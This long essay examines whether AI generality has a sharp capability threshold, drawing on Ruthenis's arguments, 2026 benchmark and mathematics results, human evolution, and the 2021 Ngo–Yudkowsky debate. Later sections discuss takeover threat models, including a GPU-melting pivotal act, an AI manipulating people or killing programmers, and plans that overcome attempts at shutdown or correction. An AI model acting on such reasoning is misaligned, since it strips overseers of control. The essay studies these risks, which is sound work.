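cfoster0 questioned whether universality has much to do with power. People have had general-purpose computers for decades and have often combined them with planning programs. The extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable account of how its surroundings might work, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited computing power, but researchers have built limited versions. cfoster0 said that these had improved results much less than other advances in AI had.

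Ruthenis answered that the ability to plan with concepts one has worked out for oneself is special, and that general intelligence produces the other advances. cfoster0 didn't think any one algorithm was responsible for so much of the progress. "Form a hypothesis and test it" is good advice in every science, but chemists made most of their progress by learning many particular facts about chemicals.

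AIXI is a serious problem for Ruthenis because it is as general as a planner can be but has no practical use. He therefore needs his planner to be efficient as well as universal. But efficiency is a matter of degree, so his definition has the same problem as the word "effectively" in Shapira's.

cfoster0 also suggested that there might be a sharp threshold that is very low. Rule 110 is universal, and so in principle is almost any system that combines an expandable memory with a fixed set of rules. Many animals may have crossed this threshold long ago, and what sets people apart may be the knowledge that language has allowed them to accumulate. Ruthenis had himself described Turing completeness and the rules of probability as low bars.

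He replied that a general planner is useful only when it can draw on a rich picture of the world. If a simple planner had worked in the small neural networks of 1995, he argued, programmers would have discovered it and used it for everything from sorting lists to recognising images. This is a good reason to think that general planning takes a lot of resources. But he also granted that animals might have the algorithm with less for it to work with. If so, an animal can cross the threshold without changing much.

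### A smooth quantity with a break at one

The commenter who had proposed the tests agreed with Ruthenis that universality is all or nothing, but expected the abilities underlying it to grow smoothly. A system's rules of thumb might become steadily more general until they could handle anything, and nothing dramatic would have to happen at that point. Ruthenis thought something would, because the system could then build new concepts on top of its own earlier ones without waiting for outside feedback. The commenter replied that AI development is already a loop in which better AI helps researchers build better AI, and saw no reason why the new loop should be much stronger.

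One reader's analogy helps to show how much room there is for both views. The reader compared general intelligence to the sum of a geometric series:

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*), if *r* is at least 0 and less than 1

Suppose each idea leads to an average of *r* further ideas. When *r* is 0.5, one idea eventually gives a total of 2, counting the original. When *r* is 0.8 the total is 5, and when it is 0.9 the total is 10. As *r* rises steadily, the total therefore grows faster and faster until *r* reaches 1, where it changes from finite to unlimited.

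The break is perfectly sharp only if the series never ends. A real system runs out of time, money or things to discover, so the case where the series stops is worth considering.

| *r* | Total after 100 terms | Total after 1,000 terms | Total with no end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 1.01 | 170 | 2.1 million | No limit |

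With 100 terms, moving from 0.99 to 1.01 less than triples the total. With 1,000 terms, the same change multiplies it by about 21,000. So Ruthenis could be right that a tiny improvement near the critical point makes an enormous difference, at least for a system that can go on developing its own ideas for a long time. But the totals at 0.8 and 0.9 are already well above the total at 0.5, so people watching would have some warning.

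This is only an analogy, and it leaves open whether anything in a real AI system behaves like *r*. Ruthenis argued in 2025 that technology tends to advance in distinct steps, since nobody arrived at the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages. Commenters gave counterexamples from AI. In one contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, entrants cut the training time to a fifteenth of the original using 21 separate innovations. Another commenter said that a chart of how well language models predict text shows no real jump when the transformer arrived, though progress may have been faster afterwards. These examples are decent evidence against sudden jumps in average performance, but they don't rule out a new mechanism appearing.

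### Language models as form-fillers

In 2023 Ruthenis thought that language models were still below the threshold. Psychologists distinguish *crystallised* intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired, from *fluid* intelligence, the ability to work out something new. Ruthenis thought language models had a vast amount of crystallised intelligence but no fluid intelligence.

Ruthenis gave the example of a variable with the made-up name "vulpnftj". If a model is told that vulpnftj equals −1 and then given a sum containing vulpnftj, it gets the answer right, though the word almost certainly wasn't in its training data. Ruthenis suggested that training had given the model something like a template with a blank for the variable's name. A more general template might have a blank for the type of equation, and a still more general one might cover mathematical reasoning as a whole.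 A question about Genghis Khan's thoughts on the meaning of life would use a different set of templates. In his view, the model could fill in its templates in an astronomical number of combinations, but it couldn't create a new one.

He admitted that this made language models very hard to test, because they had so many forms that it was difficult to think of a problem none of them fitted. He also accepted that enough forms might amount to general intelligence if the number of kinds of problem is limited, but he thought this might be a ruinously inefficient way to get there. The models' ideas seemed stale to him, and he noted that the models had made no scientific breakthroughs.

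Some readers found it odd to give GPT-4 a score of zero for general intelligence. One predicted that a good test would find modest fluid intelligence in the models of 2023, and that later models would improve fairly continuously, without a leap from nothing to human level. We can compare this prediction with what happened later.

Ruthenis became more confident of his view over the next two years. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) expected AI to keep improving, but thought that no known line of development would lead to AGI. He predicted that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, would make language models reliable at certain tasks in certain settings, but that they would "fall flat on their faces" outside those settings. He also expected the gains to be mostly limited to subjects where answers are easy to check. In the discussion that followed, he said he would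 have expected models that reason step by step to discover some compact method of reasoning that worked for as long as they needed. Instead, their reasoning seemed to break down after a certain length, and developers had to train larger or better models to extend it.

In September 2025 he commented on the blogger Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). He had spent several months using leading models for mathematics and programming, and found them worse than he expected at what he called "actual understanding". He saw no reason to think they were on a sliding scale towards general intelligence. He compared the whole industry to Cyc, a project whose staff tried to give a computer common sense by writing down facts and rules one at a time. By the figures he quoted, they had entered 30 million items, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

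Ruthenis also imagined a flowchart so large that it listed the right response to every possible series of observations. It would behave exactly like a general intelligence, but he wouldn't call it one, because it only looks things up. If we shrink the flowchart to a size that someone could build, it becomes an imitation, and he expected the imitation to get worse very quickly. He thought language models were imitations of this kind. Even so, he put the chance that they would become a transformative or catastrophic technology at about 20 per cent, and he agreed that safety policy should be largely the same whether or not they were truly general.

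By this stage his threshold is purely mechanistic, and no behaviour, however impressive, could show that a system has crossed it. But we can check his claim about imitations, at least roughly. If it is right, the models that companies can afford to build should fall well short of genuine general intelligence.

Vladimir Nesov, who replied to him, already doubted this. AI models had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Nesov thought that, after this result, nobody could rule out AGI from language models of about the current size. He thought they clearly weren't AGI yet, because they couldn't keep learning after training, but that developers might be able to add this ability without making the models bigger.

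### The record in 2026

In 2023 Ruthenis considered testing a model by inventing a new game and seeing whether it could play. ARC-AGI-3 is a similar test, made up of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and even the aim. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI model scored about 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March. The foundation scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent in July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent in September.

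These results count against Ruthenis's prediction that models would fail outside the settings they were trained for. They also look more like the gradual improvement the reader forecast than an all-or-nothing change, though the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent took only six months. But the scores come from different models by different companies, so they don't show one system developing. An average over many games can also rise steadily even if each model either grasps a game or doesn't. And Ruthenis had said in advance that success at a new game would prove little, because the game might be similar to ones the model already knew.

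The foundation got a very different score from GPT-6 Astra on the same day by changing the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. The model scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A gradualist can say that the model lacked nothing fundamental and just needed better notes. Someone who believes in the threshold can say that the planner had already formed and that better notes let it show what it could do. Both explanations are possible because Ruthenis separates mechanism from performance.

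In mathematics, models have gone beyond tests with known answers. In February 2026, Scientific American still judged AI to be nowhere near solving major open problems. That month, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to answer ten research questions with their models. Mathematicians had chosen the questions because they were unlikely to be in the training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models solved more than half, some more independently than others.

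The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than 1,000 problems, many still open. In 1946 he conjectured that as the number of points in a plane grows, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had found a counterexample, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Nature described a more modest case, in which Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics and hasn't been to university, got ChatGPT to solve another Erdős problem with a strategy that surprised specialists.

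It would be hard to call these ideas stale. But Ruthenis could answer that a model that knows every branch of mathematics will find combinations no specialist would think of, so we should expect specialists to be surprised. Nor can we infer from a problem's age how many new concepts its solution needs. He had also expected progress in mathematics, because people can check the answers.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have barely begun to examine them. A Lean proof establishes only that a result is correct, so people would have to read the proof and compare it with earlier work to find out whether the model had invented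 a new concept or combined old ones.

Ruthenis can maintain that language models are still only filling in forms, since none of these results amounts to inventing a new field of science, which was his example of definitive proof. But the comparison with Cyc now looks poor, because models small enough for companies to afford have turned out to imitate very well.

Ruthenis would also have to give up his 2023 claim that systems below the threshold would be useless for intellectual progress. If the model that refuted Erdős's conjecture has no general planner, a system can do original research without one. If it has one, AI has already crossed the threshold and nobody can say when. Ruthenis did warn that this might happen, and he would add that the jump in performance may still be coming.

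## Human evolution as evidence for a threshold

People are the only example of a general optimiser that everyone in this dispute accepts, which raises the question of whether our ancestors crossed a threshold to become general. Our lineage split from that of chimpanzees about six million years ago. Chimpanzees today crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with grass stems, while people, whose brains have much the same layout, have built nuclear power stations and landed on the Moon.

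### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, drew a lesson for AI from this history. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a larger prefrontal cortex, but their gross anatomy is otherwise nearly the same. He described them as scaled-up chimpanzee brains rather than new organs. A modest change in the brain came before an enormous change in what humans could do.

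Natural selection had little time to produce anything more elaborate. If a mutation gives its carriers an advantage of *s*, the chance that it spreads through a whole population of *N* is about 2*s*, and spreading takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. For a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is about 6 per cent and spreading takes about 875 generations. Many mutations can spread at the same time, but one that helps only in combination with another can't spread this way until the other is common. In 300,000 generations, roughly the number since the split from chimpanzees, only about 340 such mutations could spread one after another.

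Yudkowsky also argued that intelligence didn't get steadily harder to improve. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with slightly less energy, and extra thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain to save energy. Brains grew instead, so the benefits of better thinking must have continued to outweigh the energy it required. He inferred that an AI able to improve its own design might advance very quickly.

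But this argument doesn't require a threshold, because progress can be smooth even when every step brings a large benefit. Yudkowsky discussed thresholds separately. He was willing to believe that our ancestors had crossed some, but he doubted that such a young species was far past any of them, or that none lay ahead. He also thought the case for a threshold of generality was weaker than the case for one of communication. He argued that some people never manage to understand linear algebra, and that they still wouldn't understand it if they had endless time and paper and used them to simulate a great mathematician's brain by hand.

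Ruthenis thinks human thought is universal in principle, but Yudkowsky said only that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees. He thought that if a true threshold of generality existed, we were below it. If he was right, human evolution can't be an example of crossing that definitional threshold.

He himself also pointed out that there are far more people than chimpanzees, and that people are much better at telling each other what they know. We therefore can't infer from the Moon landing how much cleverer one human is than one chimpanzee.

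### Three times as many neurons

One way to compare individuals is to count their brain cells. Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a method in which researchers dissolve brain tissue into an even suspension, count the cell nuclei in small samples and scale up. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 86 billion neurons for humans, 33 billion for gorillas and 28 billion for chimpanzees. However, Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true human average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, or about 2.2 to 3.5 times the chimpanzee figure.

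Primates pack more neurons into a given volume of brain than most other mammals do, and the human brain follows the primate pattern. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel's group reported that the human brain has the mass expected for a primate with that many neurons, and the expected division of neurons between the cortex and the rest of the brain. They concluded that it is "not extraordinary within primates" except in how many neurons it has.

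The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, because elephants have more than humans. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The cortex had only about 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in a human's. The number of cortical neurons may therefore matter more than the total. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion cortical neurons. If that estimate is correct, having more of them than humans isn't enough for technology, at least in an animal with flippers.

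These counts are good evidence that human evolution didn't need a new kind of brain tissue or a new overall plan. They are weaker evidence against a mechanistic threshold, because two brains with the same number of cells can process information differently.

### Toddlers, apes and inherited knowledge

Michael Tomasello, a psychologist, and Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, put more weight on culture. Most of what a chimpanzee works out for itself is lost when it dies. People learn from each other accurately enough to keep an improvement and add to it, which Tomasello compared to a ratchet. Henrich gives the example of Burke and Wills, explorers who died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers had ordinary human brains, but they didn't know the recipe, and one person was unlikely to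 work it out in time.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested a version of this theory in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. Young children should do better than apes at everything if people are more intelligent in general, but mainly on social tasks if people have evolved a special talent for learning from others. According to Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*, the team tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged between two and three. The physical tasks included finding hidden food, comparing quantities and using a stick as a tool. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and copying a demonstrated way of opening a tube.

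Children and chimpanzees both succeeded on about 68 per cent of the physical trials, and orangutans on 59 per cent. On the social trials, children succeeded about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 33 to 36 per cent for the two ape species.

The primatologist Frans de Waal and others objected that the social comparison was unfair. The experimenters were human, so the apes had to read the gestures of another species, while the children dealt with their own, often from a parent's lap. This could explain part of the gap, though it is hard to say how much.

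Chimpanzees and children may have scored equally on physical tasks because the tests were too coarse to separate them. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, and got largely comparable results. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar finding for a bird whose brain is about the size of a walnut. All these animals may be equally good at reasoning about objects, but coarse tests could also explain the similar scores. The children were also very young, while the chimpanzees averaged ten years old. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning, and both schooling and the brain's later growth may contribute to that.

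One advantage of the cultural explanation is that it shows how a gradual improvement could have had a sudden effect without anything new in the brain. Suppose each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly. The skill then lasts for an average of 10 people, counting the first. At 95 per cent it lasts for 20, and at 99 per cent for 100. Richard Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, cites research by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland to the same effect. Each small gain in accuracy extends the skill's life by more than the last, as in the series where each idea leads to an average of *r* others.

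### Planning in apes and birds

A more specific proposal is that the human line was the first to choose actions by predicting and ranking their results, which would mean it crossed the kind of mechanistic threshold that matters most for goal-directedness. But other animals may choose actions this way too. Chimpanzees seem to build their night nests in the direction of the tree where they will feed in the morning, according to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that some bonobos and orangutans took a tool away and brought it back up to 14 hours later, when they could use it to get food. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath found in 2017 that ravens would pass up a small treat for a tool they could use later, even when they had to wait 17 hours.

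Critics think a simpler process could explain these results. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf pointed out that the ravens had already learned that the tool brought food. The ravens might have picked it because they had come to value it, without imagining the next day. In 2018, Johan Lind reported that simulated animals learning only by association reproduced much of the planning behaviour seen in apes and ravens.

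Settling the question would require an unfamiliar situation, as with the chess program that may only be looking up its replies. The critics' explanation is plausible for the ravens' tool, but it doesn't show that apes never plan. We also don't know when our own ancestors began to plan.

A chimpanzee looking for figs is already thoroughly goal-directed on Dennett's account. People differ from chimpanzees most clearly in the range of goals they can take up and means they can find. Human evolution is therefore better evidence about generality than about goal-directedness, although selection may also have favoured people who sought power, as Ngo later argued.

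### Was evolution trying to make engineers?

Human control over the world has risen so steeply, compared with anything before it, that it looks like a capability jump. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that we can infer little about AI from such a jump, because natural selection wasn't selecting for technology. A chimpanzee's survival doesn't depend on doing science or building a culture. A simple change might make chimpanzees much better at both, but selection can't favour that change for benefits that would arrive thousands of generations later. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, who may gain little from passing on what they know, even when the group gains enormously.

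Christiano concluded that evolution is gradual on the measure it selects for but can produce sudden changes on other measures. Suppose a company pays its sales staff by the number of calls they make. Profits may stay flat for years and then jump when the staff start ringing old customers, who answer faster and happen to buy more. If the company had paid staff based on profit from the start, someone would probably have tried this earlier, and profits would have risen more steadily. AI developers select for usefulness, so Christiano expected usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

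Ngo questioned both halves of this argument. He thought it about as likely as not that a simple change would make chimpanzees, or some other animal, much better at accumulating culture. Culture may be of little use to a species until its other abilities are good enough, in which case selecting for it earlier would have achieved little. He also doubted that selection was insensitive to culture's benefits. Apes sometimes help each other even when doing so disadvantages them, so selection had evidently overcome a similar obstacle.

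He was more doubtful that people would do better than evolution at spotting simple improvements, and gave only a 30 per cent chance that people would keep pursuing all such improvements. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple networks. Developers may also be unable to train directly for what they want. GPT-3's developers, for instance, trained it to predict text and hoped that other skills would follow.

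The GPT-3 example is a good one because Christiano's reasoning allows sudden changes in abilities that nobody directly trained for. He answered that these changes happen within individual training runs but not across the field. Developers compare finished models and build on the more useful ones, so the field selects for usefulness even when a single training run doesn't. But Ngo's 30 per cent is for a stricter condition than Christiano needs. Developers can overlook some good ideas and still make fairly smooth progress, provided no single missing idea matters too much. Human evolution can't show whether there is an idea that important in AI.

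Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives another reason to doubt the comparison. Before culture, evolution changed the genes slightly each generation, but almost nothing an animal learned in its lifetime reached the next one. Culture let each generation start from what the last one knew, so a sudden acceleration was to be expected. AI training doesn't start from the position animals were in before culture, because a model keeps what it learns from one training step to the next. The argument is convincing for training, but less so for what happens afterwards. A trained model that keeps little from one job to the next is in a roughly similar position to those animals, so better ways of retaining experience could still bring a smaller acceleration of the same kind.

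### The long wait for farming

Fossils of *Homo sapiens* go back about 300,000 years, and those early people already had brains about as large as ours. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. If a small change in the brain did create a general optimiser, its power over the world jumped only much later.

Some of the delay may be due to further evolution. Yudkowsky mentions a claim that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since farming began, though he thinks much of this might concern traits like digesting milk. But people took up farming independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, within a few thousand years of each other and long after their ancestors had separated, so the ability to invent it was probably much older than farming itself. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the cold,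 dry and unstable climate of the last ice age had made farming impossible.

Culture could also have produced a long wait followed by rapid growth. Suppose that in each generation a group invents new skills equal to 4 per cent of those it has. If it forgets 5 per cent, it slowly loses what it knows. If it forgets only 3 per cent, its stock of skills grows by 1 per cent a generation. The stock would take about 70 generations, or some 1,700 years, to double, so hardly anyone alive at the time would notice the growth. After 1,000 generations the stock would be about 21,000 times as large.

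A group that crosses from one side to the other passes a practical threshold, even if its members' brains and way of thinking stay the same. Living in a larger group can move people across it, because a skill is less likely to die out when more people know it. Writing can too, because it lets people recover a skill that everyone has forgotten.

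## The Ngo–Yudkowsky debate on where dangerous planning begins

Humans both do science and compete for power, so we can't learn from human evolution whether a machine could do science without seeking power. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this question in two long typed conversations moderated by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

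Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed about the extremes. Ngo accepted that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI would be very difficult. Yudkowsky accepted that AI could already beat people at quite a few tasks without being general enough even to try to take over the world. They disagreed about the range in between. Ngo thought an AI could understand the world much better than people do and still be much less *agentic*, by which he roughly meant having large-scale motives and being able to pursue them for a long time. Yudkowsky thought that the usual ways of training AI would produce that understanding and agency together much sooner than most people expected.

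A lot depended on what people would need the AI to do. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, three months to two years after the first AGI, too many groups would be able to build one that would destroy the world. He thought that to prevent this, someone would have to use an early AGI for a *pivotal act*, an action drastic enough to stop everyone else. His usual example was releasing tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, though he said he had no plans to do it. Ngo suggested using early AIs to make progress on alignment faster than people could, which would work only if AI became good enough at research before it became dangerous.

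### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky distinguished shallow from deep patterns of problem-solving. A boy who has memorised that 27 × 18 is 486 has a shallow pattern. If he understands multiplication, he can also work out the area of a hall 27 metres by 18, or the price of 27 tickets at £18 each. Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3 as an enormous collection of shallow patterns. He wanted to say that a model like it might learn the sum and not the area, but admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had shown the two to be very close.

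The deep pattern that worried Yudkowsky was a kind of search in which a system considers possible actions, predicts what each would lead to, scores the results and picks an action with a high score. He called this *consequentialism*, which in this debate has nothing to do with the ethical theory of that name. People use it to chip a stone into an axe, or to prove a theorem by looking for smaller results that would help. He thought that an AI that learned to search in a very general way for one purpose would be close to being able to do it for others, including manipulating people.

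He compared this to driving. A system trained to drive red cars well will also be able to drive blue ones, even if it has never seen one. Its makers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't expect it to lack the ability just because they trained it only on red ones.

Yudkowsky also argued that training would tend to find deep patterns because a hard problem contains many smaller problems, and a few patterns that work well together can solve all of them. He expected most kinds of training to come across such patterns before finding a separate trick for each small problem. He insisted that this was only the default outcome. Someone who knew enough could build almost any sort of mind, but he doubted that people would learn how in time.

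Yudkowsky's comparison with cars assumes part of what he needed to show. Paint makes no difference to how a car handles, but someone who can prove theorems may know very little about manipulating people. Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was bound to underestimate the connection, because people who don't know how reasoning works imagine its uses to be more separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance can also lead people to lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that anything able to see could also hear. Our ignorance of how reasoning works is therefore a reason to be less confident, but it doesn't support either position.

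### From theorems to experiments

Yudkowsky conceded that people might be able to build a shallow mind that could prove a hard mathematical conjecture. He imagined aliens who would save the world in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The shallow mind would learn a vast number of patterns by practising against itself, and make up for its lack of depth with a huge memory and a very long search. An outer program like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, could direct the search without being able to reflect on itself. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work, but he knew of nothing that ruled it out.

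Later that month, Ngo set out his own case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, and Yudkowsky added comments. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine" with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, before the world ended. He thought designing microscopic machinery was a different order of problem.

In the September conversations, Yudkowsky also conceded that the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein mattered for AI safety, though he usually treated it as tiny compared with the range of possible minds. He thought an AGI that reached the village idiot's level by training only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He pointed out that John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century, was not a narrow specialist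 and had political opinions and aims of his own.

Von Neumann is only one example, and others suggest the opposite. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, turned down a million-dollar prize for it and withdrew from public life. Yudkowsky could answer that Perelman may have been able to seek power and simply not wanted it. But then an AI might not want it either, so Yudkowsky would need to explain why training would tend to produce an AI more like von Neumann than Perelman.

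Ngo thought humans were a misleading guide to AI because evolution had shaped their brains very little for science and a great deal for gaining influence over other people. He expected an AI trained for science to reach Einstein's level as a scientist well before it was equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was broadly true, but he expected Ngo to overestimate the gap between the two abilities.

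He saw three ways in which science is more dangerous than proving theorems. People have to understand and judge the answers, whereas a computer can check a proof. The AI has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. Many kinds of science also require experiments, and choosing an experiment already involves a search over consequences. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient's rash comes from his new soap or his new jumper. She tells him to change the soap and keep wearing the jumper, because she has predicted what would happen in each case and chosen an action that will tell the two explanations apart.

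Ngo replied that modelling the real world was "a very continuous variable". He said that some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, while a person running around in a body has to model far more. Similarly, an AI that reads a file of particle collider results is in a very different position from one that watches live video from its own body. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that only analysed observations it had not helped produce might be less dangerous than an active scientist, though he couldn't think of a pivotal act it could perform.

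Ngo thought that an AI's effect on the world also varied continuously, and that doing good science required a much smaller effect than running a company. Yudkowsky answered that the size of the effect mattered less than the abilities needed to have any effect at all. He compared this to asking people in the sixteenth century for mRNA vaccines. Making one would be nearly as hard for them as making millions, because almost all the difficulty is in gaining the ability to make any.

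Making an mRNA vaccine is a good example of an ability that takes a lot of knowledge to acquire at all, but less advanced abilities can come first. People protected each other from smallpox, first with material from smallpox sores and later with cowpox, long before anyone could make an mRNA vaccine. Ngo likewise thought that an AI could have a little of the ability to reason about causing things, depending on its training. It might have memorised many ways of getting results without understanding them deeply. Yudkowsky suggested giving such an AI an example slightly outside its training data and watching it fail, and Ngo roughly agreed. An unfamiliar word similarly distinguishes a child who can sound out words from one who only recognises them.

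### Whether persistence comes free

Ngo argued that being a chief executive requires long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods, and that mathematics requires much less of these. He imagined an AI trained to run scientific experiments that last for hours or days. It might be excellent at analysing the data, but if it ran for a week or a month it would forget what it was doing. He considered long memory a specific skill and saw no reason why an AI would acquire it if training never rewarded it. He thought the same about an AI's awareness of itself.

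Yudkowsky replied by citing Transformer-XL, a language model that its developers had trained to use about 380 tokens at a time. As he remembered it, the model worked with about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase. He would have been a little surprised by a hundredfold increase, though he expected one eventually, while Yudkowsky said it wouldn't surprise him. If persistence extended beyond training in the same way, an AI trained on three-day projects could keep going for a month or even most of a year, and developers couldn't rely on short training tasks to keep it forgetful.

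The researcher Carl Shulman, who commented on Ngo's written case, pointed out another way persistence could rise quickly. An AI that makes fewer mistakes at each step can complete much longer chains of reasoning. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, it will complete a 1,000-step job about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it will succeed more than a third of the time. An AI could therefore start to complete long projects quite suddenly, even if its accuracy improved gradually and it never acquired a new way of thinking.

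Ngo also thought that people pursue goals because of emotions and rewards that evolution gave them. Without these, he said, we would be much safer but not much worse at recognising patterns. Yudkowsky replied that if pattern recognition alone were enough for a pivotal act, it would immediately become the best line of research. He replied similarly to several of Ngo's other proposals, suggesting that it is easy to make a system safe if it is too weak to save the world.

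This kind of reply changes the question from whether a capable but harmless AI is possible to whether it would be useful enough. Someone who doesn't think the world needs a pivotal act can accept all of Yudkowsky's concessions and conclude that AI could do a great deal of valuable work safely. Someone who thinks a pivotal act is needed still has to ask which one. Ngo suggested that AI might help governments monitor dangerous projects, or produce convincing evidence of the danger. Yudkowsky thought such monitoring would be either politically impossible or too weak to work, and that an AI able to persuade world leaders would be extremely dangerous. These disagreements are mostly about politics and how hard it is to change people's minds, so a better theory of planning wouldn't settle them.

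### The work before the engine

Ngo asked why a planning system had to be consequentialist. He suggested that an AI might produce plans the way the visual cortex, which processes what we see, recognises objects, without selecting its outputs for their effects. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for water that isn't wet. He argued that a plan is a path from the present to some outcome, so a system that produces good plans must somehow select paths by where they lead. He urged people to think about the work a system does before asking what kind of mechanism does it.

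He had come to this view while writing an unpublished story about time travel. In the story, the universe has to be consistent, so events can happen only if they lead to the traveller going back and causing them. The time machine's builders die, because otherwise they would have stopped the journey. Nobody plans their deaths, but the consistency requirement has the same effect as a ruthless planner.

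An outcome pump works in a similar way. Suppose a woman sets one to ensure she is never late for work again. The pump has no desires and knows nothing about her life. It brings about a future in which she is never late, perhaps because the buses improve or because she loses her job. Yudkowsky suggested thinking of an AI that maximises paperclips as a faulty time machine whose outputs lead to more paperclips. If killing its programmers would result in more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and any sufficiently powerful search for paperclips could find it. He added that a real AI would be weaker than a time machine, which could pick winning lottery numbers without rigging the draw.

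Yudkowsky thought it was hard to say where the search happens even in a cat. The cat catches mice from many different starting positions, so something about it must be finding movements that lead to a mouse. But many parts of its brain may only look up a response. These parts all help catch the mouse because evolution and past failures have adjusted them, and someone who inspected the neurons one by one might find no planning at all. Yudkowsky's view resembles Dennett's in this respect, since both start from what a system reliably achieves.

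Soares illustrated the point with a plan for founding a company. A plan that would succeed almost every time, whatever went wrong, must include ways of dealing with rivals and getting back on course, whether an AI, a person or a time machine produced it. He compared such a plan to a laser that stays on target through fog and around mirrors. People who try to shut the AI down or change its aim are like other obstacles, so a plan that is very good at overcoming obstacles will tend to overcome them too, unless someone finds a way to make an exception.

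This account of why powerful plans are dangerous is persuasive, but it doesn't support a sharp threshold. Plans can be slightly or extremely good at overcoming obstacles, and optimisation power, a measure that also ignores what produces the plans, varies continuously. To argue for a threshold, Yudkowsky and Soares have to return to what produces the plans and claim that something changes inside AI systems as they improve.

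Soares expected a "phase shift", after which AI would make plans deep enough to be dangerous. In November 2021 Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, discussed with Yudkowsky whether to expect such a shift. Shah expected AI's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they produced the kind of plan Yudkowsky feared. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Yudkowsky described a scenario in which an AI learns from video games, text and practical tasks until its planning ability passes "over a threshold". It then realises that people affect its problems and starts making plans to influence those people.

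Yudkowsky named the abilities that would improve but didn't explain what would change at the threshold. When Ngo had asked him how a machine that plays chess as well as a person differs from one that colonises galaxies, he had mentioned the ability to learn entirely new domains. Beavers build dams with specialised abilities, and he thought an AI might conceivably design microscopic machines in the same way, though not by default. But systems can learn new domains faster or slower, and he was unwilling to give more detail because he believed that an accurate public account of what AI still lacked might help someone build AGI. That worry is reasonable if he is right, but without more detail other people can't check the part of his argument that would support a mechanistic threshold.

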